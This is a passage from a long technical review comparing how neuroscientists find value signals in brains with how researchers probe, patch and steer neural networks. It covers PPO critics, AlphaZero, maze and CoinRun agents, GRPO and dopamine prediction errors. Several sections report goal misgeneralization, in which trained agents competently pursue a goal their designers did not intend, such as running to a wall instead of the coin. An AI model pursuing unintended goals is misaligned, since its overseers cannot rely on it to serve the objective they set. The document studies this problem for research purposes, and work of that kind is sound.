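Two monkeys did 97 sessions of this kind at 50 microamperes. The current biased their choices towards the juice with the wider range, and the bias grew with the difference between the ranges. The correlation across sessions was modest, at 0.34 or a little more, but very unlikely to be due to chance. In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions back to back, keeping the juices and the electrode position the same and changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias tended to change with the amounts.

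This is good evidence, since it is hard to think of another reason why a current would favour whichever juice had come in a wider range of amounts. But the argument assumes that the neurons rescale as expected, that the electrode sits among roughly equal numbers of both groups, and that the bias comes from neurons that code the offers rather than the choice. In a network, a researcher could raise the signal for one option and leave everything else alone.

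### Choosing with a damaged brain

Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, tested whether people choose consistently after damage to a region that carries value signals, low in the middle of the frontal lobe. A set of choices satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference if and only if the choices are consistent with maximising value. People with this damage were more likely to violate the axiom, and Camille and colleagues concluded that the region plays a critical role in choosing by value.

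Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, suspected that such people were fickle and not irrational. Someone with only slight preferences will sometimes choose in a circle by accident. They tested 13 people with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each person chose among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and in each category faced the same ten pairs 15 times. If every choice follows some consistent ranking, but the ranking varies from moment to moment, then for any three options:

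P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To be consistent, a person who takes A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must take A over C at least 60% of the time. None of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage found a significant violation, although a few of the tests on healthy people did. In a separate set of pairs that each came up only once, about 10% of the choices of people with ventromedial damage were circular, compared with 9% for people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 6% for healthy people.

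Yu and colleagues conclude that the region makes preferences steadier but that people can choose by value without it, perhaps because other regions compensate. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review, describes the inconsistency in preferences after such damage as small or absent. Lesions are hard to interpret. The injuries came from strokes, haemorrhages and tumour removal, and half of the people had lived with theirs for more than ten years. Researchers can't compare the same brain with and without the damage, as they could with a network.

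Temporarily silencing neurons avoids some of these difficulties, but the results conflict. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues used light to silence the lateral part of the orbital cortex in mice, and the animals' choices became much more erratic (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, 2020). Gardner and colleagues had found no effect in rats from silencing either the lateral or the medial part. Their method clearly worked, because silencing the medial part disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task. Differences in species, exact region, training or task could explain the disagreement. If two laboratories disagreed about a trained network, they could settle the matter by loading the same file.

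### Running the additivity test

Hayden and Niv's additivity test would be fairly easy to run on a network. Suppose an agent has learned by trial and error to choose between offers of apples and offers of fish, and its choices show that one fish is worth two apples to it.

1. Freeze the weights so that the agent stops learning, and check the training records to confirm that no offer ever combined apples with fish.
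2. Offer 3 apples and 2 fish together against various numbers of apples, and find the number at which the agent is indifferent. Say it is 7.
3. Using only offers of a single good, train a probe to predict an offer's worth in apples from the activations.
4. Apply the probe to the mixed offer. If the network has a common scale and the probe has found it, the answer should be about 7. If the network codes apples and fish separately, there is no reason to expect that number.
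5. Repeat the test with other mixtures, with the offers on opposite sides and with different alternatives.
6. Steer along the probe's direction, while the agent considers the mixed offer, by the amount that corresponds to one apple. The agent should now be indifferent at 8 apples.

The second step would be awkward with a monkey because finding its indifference point takes many trials, and by the end the mixture is no longer new. A frozen network doesn't learn from the trials, so the mixture is effectively new each time. The third step must leave out the mixtures because a probe trained on only a handful of them could use the thousands of activations to match almost any numbers.

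An agent that passed would very probably have a common scale for apples and fish. The relativity problem would remain, because the 7 comes from the agent's own choices.

### Unused information and idle pathways

Researchers already have complete access to many language models, and they still disagree about what they have found in them. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate one of the difficulties using a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes in a number, passes it through three hidden units and outputs the same number.

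| Hidden unit | Weight from the input | Weight to the output | Activation when the input is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 0 × 5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5. A probe on h₁ would recover the input perfectly, but changing h₁ would not change the output, because its weight is 0. Decoding value from a network's activations, or from neurons, is therefore weak evidence that the decoded value affects choices.

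Interventions can mislead too. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input and replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another. Suppose the input is 1, so that the hidden units hold 1, 0 and 1. Patching h₃ from a run on the input 5 changes the output to 5, as expected. But a researcher can also patch a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Between the two runs, h₁ rises by 4 and h₂ stays at 0, and the patch splits this rise equally, adding 2 to each unit. The hidden units now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This patch has the same effect on the output as the one on h₃, even though h₃ still holds 1 and h₂ is always 0 when the network runs normally.

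Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary", partly by using the order in which the names first appeared. They patched in activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. They chose a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. To choose the direction to patch, they used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction that has the desired effect on the output.

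| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The layer's whole activation | −8% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

The disconnected part is whatever the layer's outgoing weights multiply by zero, like h₁. Including it made the patch much stronger, so it must carry information about the order of the names, but patching it alone did nothing. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident of the right answer.

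Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network doesn't use a component because ablating it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who showed that normally inactive components downstream in a language model can compensate for an ablated one. Similarly, the orderly choices of people with frontal damage don't show that the region is inactive in healthy people.

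### Whether these are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call results like the 46.7% an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and regard such results as ordinary facts about how networks represent things. The test for an illusion is to remove the disconnected part and see whether the effect shrinks. They applied it to h₃, the unit that everyone agrees determines the output. Patching h₃ from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the output, they got only 1.8, so by this test the h₃ result is an illusion too.

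Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to show anything, because the learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They usually look for a rate of around 85%, which they had found in another model. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes nearly half of the preference is important even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

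Wu and colleagues seem right that the test can't be decisive, but a single direction had a far larger effect than the layer that contains it. One explanation is that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find this hard to believe, because their results suggest that nearly every layer between two communicating parts of a model would need such a pair.

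Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, the effects add up exactly. Patching the whole hidden layer from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4. Patching the most effective single direction raises it by about 8.3, and patching the remainder lowers it by about 4.3.

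Training a direction to have a larger effect can find one that changes a network's output more than replacing the whole input does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change the answer about a film review. Patching that direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effects came close to that target across fourteen models.

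One safeguard is to compare every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. Someone testing a supposed value direction could do this by swapping the network's whole state between a preferred option and a rejected one. If patching the direction shifts choices further than the full swap does, the excess probably reflects how the researcher found the direction more than how the network chooses. Steering needs at least as much care, because the researcher also decides how large a vector to add.

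### Where a fact is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a network is where the network stores it. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J reproduced correctly, and located each one with a method called causal tracing. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" will usually fail if random noise scrambles its representation of "Space Needle". The researchers restored the original activations at one place at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. A large recovery suggests that the place holds information about the fact.

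They then edited the weights of various layers to make the model give a false answer, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. At layer 6, the standard place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

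These percentages need some care because the average edit score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, tracing results and edit success did become related, though the choice of layer still mattered much more. In both cases, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Makelov and colleagues suggest this is because an edit can activate an idle pathway in a layer that never held the fact.

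The same caution applies to goals. If steering at one layer changes a model's choices, then later layers respond to the altered activations, but the model may normally compute its preferences elsewhere.

### More than one explanation

The three-unit network also shows how several explanations can fit equally well. Take any direction of length 1 that combines h₁, h₂ and h₃ in the proportions a, b and c. Patching along it has exactly the effect of replacing the input whenever:

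(a + c) × (2b + c) = 1

Using h₃ alone (a = b = 0, c = 1) satisfies this, as do the equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ and infinitely many other combinations. The effect of the patch alone gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Makelov and colleagues prefer h₃ because it is an individual unit, but they concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, since a different choice of axes for the hidden layer would give the mixture the role of h₃. They think real models are different because the new axes would have to mix activations from separate components. Wu and colleagues accept that the network copies its input in two ways at once, as x − x + x does.

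The problem also arises in real models such as GPT-2 Small, where Makelov and colleagues found two directions for the order of the names at one point in the model. They found one by distributed alignment search and the other from the known workings of later parts of the model. Patching the first removed 140.7% of the model's preference for the right name, and patching the second removed 111.5%. A figure over 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average after patching. Because their effects differ, the two directions can't be the same, but Makelov and colleagues regard both as faithful to how the model works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines more generally whether explanations of this kind are identifiable, meaning that only one fits a given network.

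### Deciding what would count as value

Everyone in the dispute over the three-unit network could see all six of its weights and check the sums. They disagreed about what it takes for a direction to represent something, and no further measurement could have settled that. People can disagree about value in the same way. The juice-drop actor finished with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, although its third and fourth actions were equally rewarding. The actor values only the third action if "value" means whatever drives choice, but its weights aren't values at all if the word means expected juice.

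Complete access to a network removes much of what has kept the argument about the orbitofrontal cortex going. Researchers can read every activation without recording noise, so they avoid the risk that an electrode happened to land among unusual cells. They can also control confounds more easily, because they can vary an offer's worth while holding its wording, its position and the alternatives fixed, then do the reverse, as many times as necessary.

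But complete access also makes it easier to mistake something else for a value signal. A monkey experiment yields recordings from a few hundred neurons, whereas a network contains unlimited directions, and searching enough of them will turn up some that predict the network's choices and some that change them. The safest course is to decide what a value signal must do before looking for one. Choice theory can supply some requirements, such as that the signal be equal for options the system treats as equally good, even when they are of different kinds. The designers of some reinforcement learning agents have already chosen a definition by training one of the outputs to estimate future reward.

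## Value heads in reinforcement learning agents

Researchers call an output of this kind a value head, or critic. The designers know which number it is and what they trained it to predict, so they don't have to search for it. Knowing what the output estimates doesn't establish whether the agent's actions depend on that estimate. This varies with the training method, and in some agents the actions don't depend on it at all.

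### Value and advantage

A critic estimates the value function, V(s), usually with a discount that multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra step before it arrives. This value depends on how the agent behaves, so a chess position that a grandmaster would win has a low value for an agent that would blunder and lose.

V(s) can't rank the actions available in a state, but the advantage of each action can:

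A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If the agent can expect a reward of 6 from its current state (V) and 8 if it jumps (Q), jumping has an advantage of +2. Subjective value, as neuroeconomists use the term, is closer to Q than to V because it belongs to an option rather than a state.

### How a critic trains an actor

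Many agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. The actor plays for a while, and the training program records each state, action and reward. For each step, the program then uses the critic to compute a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that followed. Because an action can have delayed effects, the program estimates its advantage by adding up the errors from that step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

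Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The setting λ, also between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. Suppose the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, and the critic's estimate is 6 before a jump and 8 in mid-air. Ignoring the discount, the first error is 0 + 8 − 6 = +2, so the jump looks good. But the agent then lands beside an enemy, where the estimate is 3, so the second error is 0 + 3 − 8 = −5. With λ at 0.95, and counting just these two steps, the advantage of jumping is 2 + 0.95 × (−5) = −2.75.

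The program makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so this jump becomes rarer. PPO limits the size of each adjustment. At a typical setting, if the actor took an action with probability 0.30 and the action had a positive advantage, raising that probability beyond 0.36 doesn't improve the objective until the program collects new experience. Meanwhile, the critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and targets based on the rewards that followed.

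The critic affects the actor only through these adjustments. When the trained agent plays, it feeds its observations into the policy and picks an action from the resulting probabilities. Deleting the critic at this point would leave every probability unchanged. A PPO value head can therefore track expected reward very well and still fail the last step of the neuroeconomists' procedure, because changing it doesn't change the agent's choices. Electrically stimulating a monkey's value neurons, by contrast, did shift its choices.

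Some PPO agents use separate networks for the actor and the critic, while in others the two share most of their layers. In a shared network, deleting the critic removes only the last few weights, which estimate value from the shared activations. Training the critic helped to shape the shared layers, so they may still carry information about value that the actor uses.

### A value head that affects every move

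*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network has two outputs. Given a position, the policy head produces a probability for each move, and the value head estimates the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. The value head learns to predict how each game ended, and the policy head learns to match the moves AlphaZero chose after looking ahead.

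AlphaZero looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one pass at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a pass into four stages:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves already in the tree, taking the one with the highest score each time.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Run the value head on that position.
4. Carry the estimate back along the path, updating the average value of every move on it.

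*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the selection score in a simple form:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found so far for move a, P is the policy head's probability for it, N(s) counts visits to the position, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move. C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times:

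| Move | Average value (Q) | Probability (P) | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.57 |
| b | 0.55 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.61 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.70 |

The search tries c next. Move c has the lowest average value of the three, but the policy head gives it a fairly high probability and the search has barely explored it. If the value head keeps rating the resulting positions at about 0.2, c's score drops below b's after two more visits, and the search switches to b. When the search ends, AlphaZero normally plays the move it has visited most.

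In chess, AlphaZero examines about 80,000 positions a second in this way. If someone fixed the value head's output at zero, all moves would have the same average value except where the search reached the end of a game. The search would then visit moves roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities, and most of the benefit of looking ahead would disappear.

How much an agent's play depends on its value head varies by game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of being given the rules. In Go, MuZero kept improving with much longer searches than it had used in training. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and MuZero played well even when the policy network chose the moves alone. The policy network had apparently learned most of what the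 search could add. So even when a system is built around its value head, its actions may depend on that head less than the design suggests.

Errors in such a value head show in the agent's behaviour. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents to cross a small maze and then moved the gaps in its walls. The value head still gives a high estimate for the square in front of a gap that has closed. Bumping into the wall carries no penalty, so the search can return to that square repeatedly, and discounting lowers the average estimate only slowly. The agent would find the new route with enough searching, but Tamassia and Böhmer got nearly optimal play from much less by making the search greedier, keeping parts of the tree between moves and blocking paths that returned to the same square.

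A label also doesn't show what an estimate is based on. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the value head's output from concepts that human players use. Early in training, the count of pieces on each side was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important predictors only later. McGrath and colleagues point out that their method finds correlations, so it can't establish that AlphaZero's estimates depend on these concepts.

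### The coin and the wall

In chess, the value head predicts the result of the game, which is also what the moves are meant to achieve, and self-play exposes the network to many kinds of position. Other agents train in narrower conditions, where several different goals would earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the conditions change. They use "goal misgeneralization" to mean that an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

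In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put it somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and carried on quite skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

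Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image affected the estimate most, and the end wall stood out at least as strongly as the coin.

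Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent wanted to reach the end wall, as this value head might suggest, by making the wall permeable. An agent that wanted to be at the position with the critic's highest value estimate should have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still heading right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall and was lower once it had passed.

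The designers had rewarded collecting the coin, the critic had learned to respond to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. During training, the coin, the wall and moving right always occurred together. A wall ahead meant 10 points were coming, so a critic that responded to the wall predicted reward as well as one that responded to the coin, and an actor that kept moving right collected every coin. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning the actor and the critic tend to learn different patterns from the same experience.

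The experiment covers only one game, and neither the actor nor the critic had encountered a permeable wall before. It is also unclear whether a tendency to move right counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether the behaviour is easier to predict by assuming that the agent is pursuing some reward than by assuming that it follows a fixed set of responses. In a small grid world, this test correctly distinguished an agent that went to the wrong place from one that got stuck. They did not apply it to CoinRun because the calculation would be too large.

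The critic still served its purpose, which was to predict reward in the training levels well enough to improve the actor. But its estimates don't describe what the agent pursues. Even accurate estimates can mislead on this point, because an actor can pursue the wrong thing while its critic correctly predicts how little reward will follow.

### Looking for value inside the policy network

Even if the critic is unreliable, the policy network might contain an estimate of value, since choosing good actions seems to require some idea of how well the agent is doing. In a LessWrong post, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such an estimate in PPO agents trained to play the two-player game Pong. They wanted an unsupervised probe, which must find value in the activations without being given the correct values.

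They exploited the fact that whatever is good for one player in Pong is equally bad for the other. The probe produces a number f(s) from one player's view of the game and f(s′) from the other's, and training minimises:

(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first part pushes the two numbers to be opposites. The second, weighted by α, stops the probe from simply answering zero to everything.

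The probe had some success in finding value in late layers of the critic's network, but not in the policy network. In some layers it found which side the ball was on, or which side it was approaching. The formula helps explain this. The side the ball is on also reverses when the players swap views, so a probe that outputs +1 for one side and −1 for the other has a loss of zero. An accurate estimate of value can have a higher loss. In an even rally, it might be 0.2 for one player and −0.2 for the other, which gives a loss of 1.28α.

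Supervised probes trained on the value head's outputs did find value in the policy network. That is weak evidence that the policy uses it, because a probe could estimate a player's prospects from the ball's position. Dumas and colleagues describe the project as an initial exploration and did not measure their probes' accuracy. Their agent's estimates of its own prospects were also poor, staying close to even until the ball had passed a player. The policy network may contain no estimate of value, or one that more prominent features hide.

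Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, took a more systematic approach. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun, either with one network for both jobs or with separate networks. They then estimated how much the activations reveal about various things. For PPO, separating the networks changed the amounts as follows:

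| What the activations reveal | Actor, compared with a shared network | Critic, compared with a shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one moment directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the specialisation with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the agent needs to know only whether the part in front of it is defective. To predict future reward, it needs to know how many parts are left, since each one is a chance to earn more. A network that kept only the information needed for this prediction could not support a perfect policy, because it would not represent whether the current part is defective.

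The 37% rise in the actor is surprising, because nobody had trained the separate actor to predict reward. The actor may have become better at extracting information about future reward from the screen, or the critic, through the advantages, may have led the agent into situations where the screen contains more of it. Garcin and colleagues found no significant change in the fraction of the available information that the actor's activations retained, which favours the second explanation. A probe that finds value in a policy network may therefore be picking up information that is already in what the agent sees.

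### Editing a goal in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched the policy, rather than the critic, for whatever directs it towards a target. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by PPO to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

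Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances in each maze was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the outcome after allowing for the number of steps. Straight-line distance through walls doesn't make the walk any longer, so the network's preference for the cheese over the corner seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks.

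The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the active spot followed the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

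Manually setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze rather than to the real cheese. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the typical probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track cheese.

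These channels appear to represent where the cheese is, not how much the network favours it. Moving the active spot resembles moving the cheese, just as swapping the positions of two juices on a monkey's screen changes where the monkey looks but not which juice it likes. An edit to value would change how readily the network gives up the corner to get the cheese, while leaving the cheese's represented location the same.

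Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with the cheese present and with it removed. Subtracting the vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They found that subtracting it often amounts to hiding the cheese from the network. Adding a vector for the top right corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. If either vector measured worth, one would expect both adding and subtracting it to have an effect, at least until the preference was as strong as it could get.

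A follow-up on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined its last convolutional layer, which is much nearer the output. Many channels there have a simple meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". Following them leads to the cheese when it is in its usual block, but they often point to the top right when it is elsewhere. The network has largely selected a direction by this stage, so the mechanism that compares the cheese with the corner probably acts earlier.

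### Preferences and plans in newer agents

More recently, Brown and Young (2026) started from choices, as neuroeconomists do. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they used PPO to train 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again, usually with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

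They then gave each object a score for each agent, on the assumption that:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should pick A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88%. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and for the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. Training had not required this consistency, because no agent had been rewarded for choosing between two goals.

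The scores also showed that agents kept favouring features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the new features. Shape usually affected the scores more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze agent, which learned to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The features an agent favours evidently depend on details of the network and the objects.

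These scores are a utility function in the economists' sense, and Brown and Young obtained them without reading a value head. They don't show that the agents compute anything like a score, because an agent that goes to whatever most resembles its training goal would also choose consistently. But the scores could supply the behavioural evidence in a search for value, and they would predict what an agent does in a new maze better than a critic trained on only one kind of goal.

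Some evidence also suggests that a policy can contain evaluation that nobody built into it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent had no search procedure and no explicit model of the game. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes predicted this far more accurately from the agent's activations than from the board itself. With only 160 adjustable numbers, the probes are unlikely to have computed the plan themselves.

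In one example, the decoded plan began with an obvious route for a box, then changed to a longer one when the first proved impossible. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent by altering the plan in its activations, which is much better evidence of an influence on behaviour than the Pong probes provide. The agent must somehow distinguish good plans from bad ones, but it may do so without computing an overall number for each. The probes recovered where the boxes would go, but not the agent's estimate of how good that plan was.

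### Language models with and without a critic

When developers train a language model by PPO, the state is the text so far and each action is the next token, a word or part of one. The critic estimates from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished answer will get. This takes a lot of memory and computation, because the critic is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). As with any PPO agent, the critic isn't needed after training, so developers can discard it before anyone uses the model.

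*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that does without a critic, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the average reward of the group replaces the critic's estimate. *Every Step Counts* (2026) gives the formula:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Only the first and last are correct, so the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

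| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training then makes the tokens in the first and fourth answers more likely and those in the other two less likely. The exact advantages depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The other common convention divides by one less than the number of answers, which would give about +0.87 and −0.87.

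If only the first answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. An advantage therefore measures how an answer compares with the model's other attempts, so the same correct answer can get +1.73, +1 or 0.

The mean of 0.5 roughly estimates V(s) for the question, since it approximates the model's chance of answering correctly. But the training program computes it outside the network, from finished answers, and doesn't use it after the update. The mean also doesn't estimate the value of a half-written answer, so in the basic method every token of an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong step that the model later corrected.

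Other kinds of agent may not need a critic either. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the idea beyond language models and reports results that match or exceed PPO's on standard benchmarks. DeepSeek used group-relative training on a larger scale for its reasoning model R1, and *Every Step Counts* compares its method only with others that have no critic. A model trained this way has no output labelled "value", even in the files left over from training. It might still have learned to estimate how well an answer is going, but researchers would have to find that estimate without a label, as they would in a brain.

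## Reward circuits in animals and reward signals in language-model training

Value signals aren't labelled in brains or in language models, but neuroscientists had a good idea of where to look in the brain. An animal's reward comes from its own brain, where evolved circuits deep inside determine whether food, warmth or company counts as good. Other neurons signal whether things are turning out better or worse than expected. These structures are in much the same place in every monkey and work throughout its life. A language model's reward comes from a separate program that runs during training and normally doesn't run when people use the model.

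### Prediction errors in dopamine neurons

Suppose a rat has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then plays a tone together with the light, followed by the same food. The rat learns almost nothing about the tone, because the light already predicted the food. Leon Kamin first demonstrated this effect, which psychologists call blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that blocking ruled out the older assumption that animals connect any cue with any reward that comes soon after it. Animals seem to learn only when something violates a prediction.

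In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates predictions from moment to moment instead of once per trial. The prediction error at each moment is the same quantity that a critic supplies when it trains an actor:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) and V(s′) are now the future reward that the animal expects just before and just after an event. Suppose a light comes on without warning and one unit of juice always follows. Ignoring the discount, the formula gives these errors:

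| Event | Reward (r) | V(s′) | V(s) | Error | Firing of dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives with no light before it | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Rises |
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Rises |
| Juice arrives after the light, as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Falls |

The last column closely matches what Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997 from the midbrains of macaques. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded showed this pattern.

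If these bursts of firing drive learning, triggering one artificially should undo blocking. Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They stimulated dopamine neurons as the fully predicted reward arrived, and the rats learned about the added cue. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes a similar experiment in which researchers inhibited the neurons instead. The results suggested that the neurons encode the prediction error, not the prediction.

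Dopamine responses are also related to subjective value as neuroeconomists measure it. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) reports recordings from 83 neurons while monkeys saw cues for three gambles. Each gamble offered two equally likely amounts of juice: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so neurons that coded errors in millilitres should have responded equally to all three wins. The responses instead reflected marginal utility, which is how much the extra juice was worth to the monkey at that level. The researchers had worked this out from the monkey's choices in a separate task.

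### Where the dopamine account falls short

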